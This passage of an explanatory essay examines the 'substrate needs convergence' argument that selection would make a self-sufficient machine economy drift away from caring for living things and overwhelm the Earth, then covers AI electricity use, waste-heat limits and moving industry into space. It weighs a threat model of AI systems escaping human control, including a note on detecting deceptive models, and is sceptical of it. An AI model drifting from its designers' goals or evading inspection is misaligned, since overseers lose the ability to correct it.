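3. Selection will favour these parts over those that serve only the system's original goals.
4. No possible system has enough control to keep this in check for ever.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
6. Machines have a competitive advantage, so they will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

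The theory does not require any machine to want to harm anyone. In the simulated market of language models, selection made agents worse at arithmetic although no agent intended it, and Landry expects selection to erode an AI system's concern for living things in the same way. *Substrate Needs Convergence* (WillPetillo, 2024) limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, so it does not apply to anything that exists today.

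*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, argues that life and machines need incompatible conditions. The chemistry of life mostly takes place between −100°C and 500°C, whereas silicon compounds react between 500°C and 3,000°C. Life needs water and oxygen, which corrode machines. People could survive only behind a barrier, which would have to remain perfect forever because a single gap could let machines multiply among living things. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and they would have no reason to, since they could do any work and produce any ideas better than people could.

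Making chips does not require a hot planet. Manufacturers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C, but they do it in a furnace, and the people beside it work at room temperature. Chip factories also use huge amounts of very pure water, so a dry planet would not suit a machine economy. The danger comes from quantity, because enough furnaces, data centres and mines would take up the land and heat the air whatever temperature each ran at.

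A reader of Yen's summary made a different objection. The claim that machines would abandon the barrier assumes that they care about people only in exchange for something useful. If engineers could build an AI system that cared about people for their own sake, it would not need anything in return. Landry replied that two systems can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning the way they obtain and use energy. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that many people spend money to protect whales and ancient trees, which live very differently from them and give them nothing in return.

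### Must selection prevail over design?

People who discussed *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* agreed that its argument depends mostly on the claim about control. The essay illustrates this claim with cancer but does not try to prove it. Cells gain an advantage over their neighbours by dividing when they should not. The immune system destroys most of these cells, but sometimes one escapes and kills the whole body.

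Selection and control can also reach a balance. Suppose that in a machine society, parts that have drifted towards growth multiply 10% faster than the rest, while inspectors find and remove half of them in each generation. Their share is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 per generation, so every drifting lineage dies out. If one part in a million newly drifts each generation, the drifting share settles at about 2.2 in a million (1/0.45), even though selection keeps favouring these parts. As with tests for deceptive models, this depends on detection, and the drifting parts would spread if the inspectors caught too few of them.

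One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* made the same point in words, arguing that engineers run many systems with very low failure rates, and that spare capacity and backups cancel small errors before they build up. Defenders of the theory responded by citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, after the company had supposedly tightened its controls. They added that backups work well for software that stays the same, but an AI system that keeps learning would develop faults nobody had thought to look for. The inspectors in the calculation above would catch none of those faults.

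They also argue that control gets harder as a system grows, because more parts can interact in more ways. Elephants are a counterexample. An elephant has many times as many cells as a person, so it should get far more cancer, yet a smaller share of elephants die of it. Elephants carry about 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while people have one. Their control over cancer grew stronger as their bodies evolved to be larger, and designers who understood the problem might strengthen control deliberately. The comparison is limited because an elephant has to suppress cancer for only about 70 years, while Landry's claim concerns all future time.

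People may not need a guarantee that a barrier between machines and living things will last forever. If the barrier had a one in a million chance of failing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed. It would fail eventually, but by then people might have died out or changed beyond recognition for other reasons. A single gap need not be fatal, because machines that broke through would be taking land and metals that other machines might want, and those machines could have their own reasons to stop them.

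Landry has identified a real pressure, which the designers of a self-sufficient machine economy would have to resist continuously. The evidence does not show that they would inevitably fail. Without a proof, the claim that no amount of control could be enough deserves much less confidence than its supporters give it.

### How much electricity AI uses now

Today's machines affect the planet mainly through the power stations that supply them. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.5% of the 32,402 terawatt-hours the world generated that year, a total reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). AI's own share was smaller, because data centres also handle video streaming, online shopping and other work.

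Data centres' share of world electricity demand is rising. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from data centres grew by 17% that year, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. Use by centres that specialise in AI grew by 50%. The IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA raised this forecast to 1,000 terawatt-hours in November 2026. Shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment are limiting growth.

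Two trends make longer forecasts very uncertain. The energy an AI model needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold each year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But people are also using AI more for jobs such as making videos or running AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

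This electricity use adds very little heat to the planet directly. Over a year, 485 terawatt-hours averages 0.055 terawatts, or about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the atmosphere traps about 20,000 times as much heat. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of those from electricity generation. For now, the kind of power station that supplies the servers matters more to the climate than the heat they give off.

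### The heat limit

If energy use kept growing, heat would become a problem even with no carbon emissions at all. Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, whether it runs a furnace or a chatbot. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so warming it by 1 watt per square metre takes 510 TW. People now use about 20 TW. Energy use would have to grow by a factor of 25.5, and at a growth rate of *g* per year this takes

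ln 25.5 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If energy use grew by 2.5% a year, close to the average since the mid-1960s, this would take about 131 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 4.7 years.

One watt per square metre would not be a catastrophe. If waste heat warms the planet about as effectively as greenhouse gases do, it would eventually raise the average temperature by roughly 0.8°C. The trouble is how soon a steadily growing economy would reach ten times as much, which might mean 8°C:

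| Growth in energy use | Time to 1 watt per square metre | Time to 10 watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year | About 230 years | About 400 years |
| 2.5% a year | About 130 years | About 220 years |
| Doubling every two years | About 9 years | 16 years |
| Doubling every year | Under 5 years | 8 years |

The starting figure for energy use has little effect on the dates. Frank and colleagues use 22 TW, which includes the energy in the plants that people harvest. Starting from 22 TW would bring the first date forward by about four years if energy use grew 2.5% a year, and by seven weeks if it doubled every year.

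The growth rate matters far more. World energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the limit is more than two centuries away. Binder calculated that an economy of robots that reinvested everything would double every year, and its energy use would double too if it grew as fast as output. If data centres' electricity use grew at 17% a year, they would use as much as the whole world does now after about 27 years and would alone reach 510 TW after 58, though nobody expects them to grow that fast for so long.

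The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Coal, gas, nuclear fission and fusion all release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Wind turbines and dams add no extra heat, because friction would have turned the energy of the moving air and water into heat anyway. The heat added by solar panels depends on what they cover. Over dark forest or ocean they add very little, since the surface was already absorbing most of the light. Desert sand reflects roughly 35% of sunlight, and panels only about 10%. Panels covering the Sahara, which receives 1,800 TW of sunlight, would therefore absorb about 450 TW more than the sand does. They would generate 360 TW of electricity, and the extra heat would average nearly 0.9 watts per square metre over the whole Earth. A machine economy could delay the problem by putting its panels on dark surfaces, but most of those are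 forest, farmland or sea.

No economy can keep doubling its energy use for long on one planet, whether people or machines run it. *The Grass of the Universe* (Likavčan, 2025) develops this point using Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's suggestion that astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations because exponential growth cannot last. On that view, technology has to fit back into the biosphere or collapse. Lovelock thought instead that people must be the first intelligent beings in the universe, because an earlier civilisation's AI would have spread everywhere by now. The lack of any sign of aliens fits both ideas and several others, so it is poor evidence for either.

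### Moving industry into space

Machines that moved into space would no longer warm the Earth, because a factory in orbit gives off its heat into space. Machines trying to grow would also have a strong reason to leave, since the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts.

Machines in space would still have to get rid of their heat. On Earth, air and water carry heat away cheaply, but in a vacuum a machine can only radiate it. At 27°C, a flat panel radiates about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. An industry using 510 TW would need about 555,000 square kilometres of such panels, roughly the area of France. Hotter panels could be smaller. Until somebody can make the panels from material on the Moon or asteroids, instead of launching them from Earth, staying on Earth will be much cheaper.

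Moving most industry into space would not be enough if the rest kept growing on Earth. With nine-tenths of all energy use in space, the total could grow tenfold before the Earth reached the same limit, but if energy use doubled every year, that would take only 3.3 years. Only a fixed cap on energy use on Earth would remove the problem, and industry in space could then grow without harming anything here. Any energy beamed down to Earth would count towards the cap.

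Such a limit would also have to apply to machines that would rather stay on Earth. If most machines left, the rest would have more land and metal, and any that ignored the limit could grow fastest. Landry worries about this same pressure, but here inspectors could measure it. Infrared satellites can already detect the heat from a single power station, so an industry large enough to heat the planet would be very hard to hide.
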